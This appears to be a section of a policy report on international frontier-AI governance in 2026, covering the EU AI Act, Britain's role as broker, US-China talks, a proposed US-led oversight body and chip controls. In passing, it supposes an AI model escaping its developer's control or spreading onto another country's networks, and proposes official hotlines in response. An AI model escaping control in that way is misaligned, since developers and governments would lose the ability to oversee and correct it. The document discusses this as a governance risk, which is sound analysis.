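The European Commission can't offer to change the AI Act in a negotiation, because the Act is already in force and only the European Parliament and the member states can amend it. It can instead offer flexibility over guidance and evidence, such as accepting test reports in a common format. The Commission would like other countries to build on its Code of Practice, and American officials would like it to regulate American companies less.

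The June export controls also gave European governments a reason to distrust rules written in Washington. The Dutch state secretary Aerdts (2026) confirmed to parliament that users had abruptly lost access to Anthropic's models because of a domestic American decision, which Europe had no say in and no right to appeal. Later that month, leading AI companies went to the G7 summit in France to argue that frontier AI needed global rules. Li (2026) observed in *G7 AI talks reveal trust gap behind US model power* that American strategic interests were increasingly shaping those rules.

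Britain has strong testing expertise but few leading developers of its own, and the most important one in London, Google DeepMind, belongs to an American company. Burnham presents this as an advantage. *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports him saying that Britain's expertise and its relationships with the US, the EU and China could make it an "honest broker". Staying out of the Call may have helped him keep that role, though the government later worked with those who wrote it. In the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the two countries promise closer cooperation on AI security and international governance.

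A broker also needs some independence, and Britain has a lot to lose by annoying Washington. Days before Burnham took office in July, British diplomats tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology companies, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026). In September, on the day Burnham met Trump in New York, *Burnham and Trump strike UK-US defence AI deal* (Koopman, 2026) reported that he would announce a new agreement on military AI.

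The UK-US Tech Prosperity Deal, an older arrangement, would give the two countries a direct way to align AI policy and develop standards together. But it rests on an informal memorandum, and *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) describes only a partial revival after talks stalled. The two sides still disagree about Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, and the US has threatened 100% tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes. American negotiators could ask for concessions on the tax or the safety rules in return for supporting the Compact.

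### Beijing's organisation and its talks with Washington

China says it wants global AI rules, but through institutions where the United States has less influence. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, probably based in Shanghai. He warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. The proposal appeals to governments that want access to the technology and have no frontier developers to regulate.

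At the G20 meeting in Chapel Hill, China's vice commerce minister, Jiang Chenghua, argued that the UN should be the main channel for setting standards, according to Yicai's *二十国集团创新部长会议在美国北卡罗来纳州举行* (2026). Jiang also promoted open-source AI and called for open, non-discriminatory standards and supply chains. The call for open supply chains is partly about chips. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since 2022, and Beijing sees the controls as an attempt to hold back China's development.

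Chip controls complicate any agreement that relies on compute. American officials see them as a source of bargaining power, while Chinese officials have little reason to accept inspections under a system that also denies them chips. China could open its data centres to inspectors in return for chips, but the United States would then be strengthening its main competitor before it knew whether the inspections worked.

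Talks about narrower dangers have gone better. American and Chinese officials held their first government meeting on AI in Geneva in May 2024, where the Americans raised Chinese misuse of AI and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. That November, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should keep control of any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement required neither side to give up anything it wanted to do, and nobody set up a way to verify it. The two governments also backed each other's UN resolutions on AI that year.

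The gap between the US and China had grown by July 2026, judging by Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026). But GCSP argued the same year that the two countries agree on AI's deadliest risks. The best candidates for an agreement are dangers that neither government could exploit safely, such as a model that escapes its developer's control or helps terrorists make a biological weapon. The two governments could begin by naming officials who would call each other if a model from one country escaped onto the other's networks. This would require no inspections or changes to chip controls, and it might stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack.

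### Three company leaders and a US-led body

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic put forward plans for a body led by the United States. The Call does not solve the problem that an institution without the United States would have to study the most capable models from outside. A US-led body could work from the start with the companies that build them.

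Other governments would have to decide how far to trust a US-led body. If the United States chose the tests and could also cut off access, Europeans would be in much the same position as they were in June. They would probably want a vote on standards, access to the full test results and notice before a shutdown. China is unlikely to join a body led by its rival, particularly one that American companies helped to design.

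The companies' support still weakens the argument that any international oversight would ruin American developers. Their support is also self-interested, since a single body could replace several regulators and might write rules that suit the largest companies.

### An agreement without China

Whether the US, UK and EU could succeed without China depends on their goals. They don't need Chinese consent for common reporting, testing and security. Most leading developers are American and sell in all three markets, so rules in those markets could cover most frontier AI development. The AI Act also applies to Chinese companies that sell models in the EU. Better protection for model weights matters more if China stays outside, because its intelligence services are among those most likely to steal them.

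The agreement would be weaker against models whose weights anyone can download, many of which come from Chinese developers. If one of these models could help someone plan a biological attack, a European ban would keep it out of commercial products, but criminals could still download it. Western governments could reduce the harm by testing such models soon after release and warning laboratories, hospitals and software companies.

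China's absence matters most for a pause or a cap on training. If the US, UK and EU agreed to stop training larger models, Chinese developers who were eight months behind and continued at the same speed would catch up in eight months. A shorter pause could be useful, especially if developers used it to fix a specific fault. A longer one would require either China's agreement or chip controls strict enough to slow its developers. Stricter controls would make that agreement harder to get, so governments would have to choose which approach to try first.

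Washington's point about China is a good argument against a long unilateral pause but a poor one against audits or incident reports. For example, an American company doesn't lose its lead by reporting the theft of a model to three governments.

### Europe and Britain without Washington

The EU is already acting without the US, since it can inspect and fine American companies that sell models in the EU. Britain could join in by passing laws with similar duties and agreeing to share confidential results. The EU AI Office's legal powers would complement the testing expertise of Britain's AI Security Institute, and British experts might help with European inspections if the Commission decided they met its independence rules.

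Other countries could join this arrangement. Norway, Canada and Australia signed the Call, and Canada and Australia already take part in the joint testing network. If several small markets each required a different test, a company might delay its releases there. Delaying would be much harder if those markets and the EU all required the same test.

The United States could respond with tariffs, and Britain is more exposed than the EU because it has a smaller market and close defence ties with Washington. The US could also tell American companies not to share certain technical details, or block exports of a model altogether, as it did in June.

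An agreement between the EU and the UK would have the least effect on models that companies use only inside the United States. The AI Act may apply to some of these models, but a regulator would first have to learn that they existed, and British law would not help with that. If an American laboratory kept its best model private and used it to build the next one, the EU's AI Office could question the company and threaten fines, but its inspectors would need cooperation from the company or the US government to see what was running in an American data centre.
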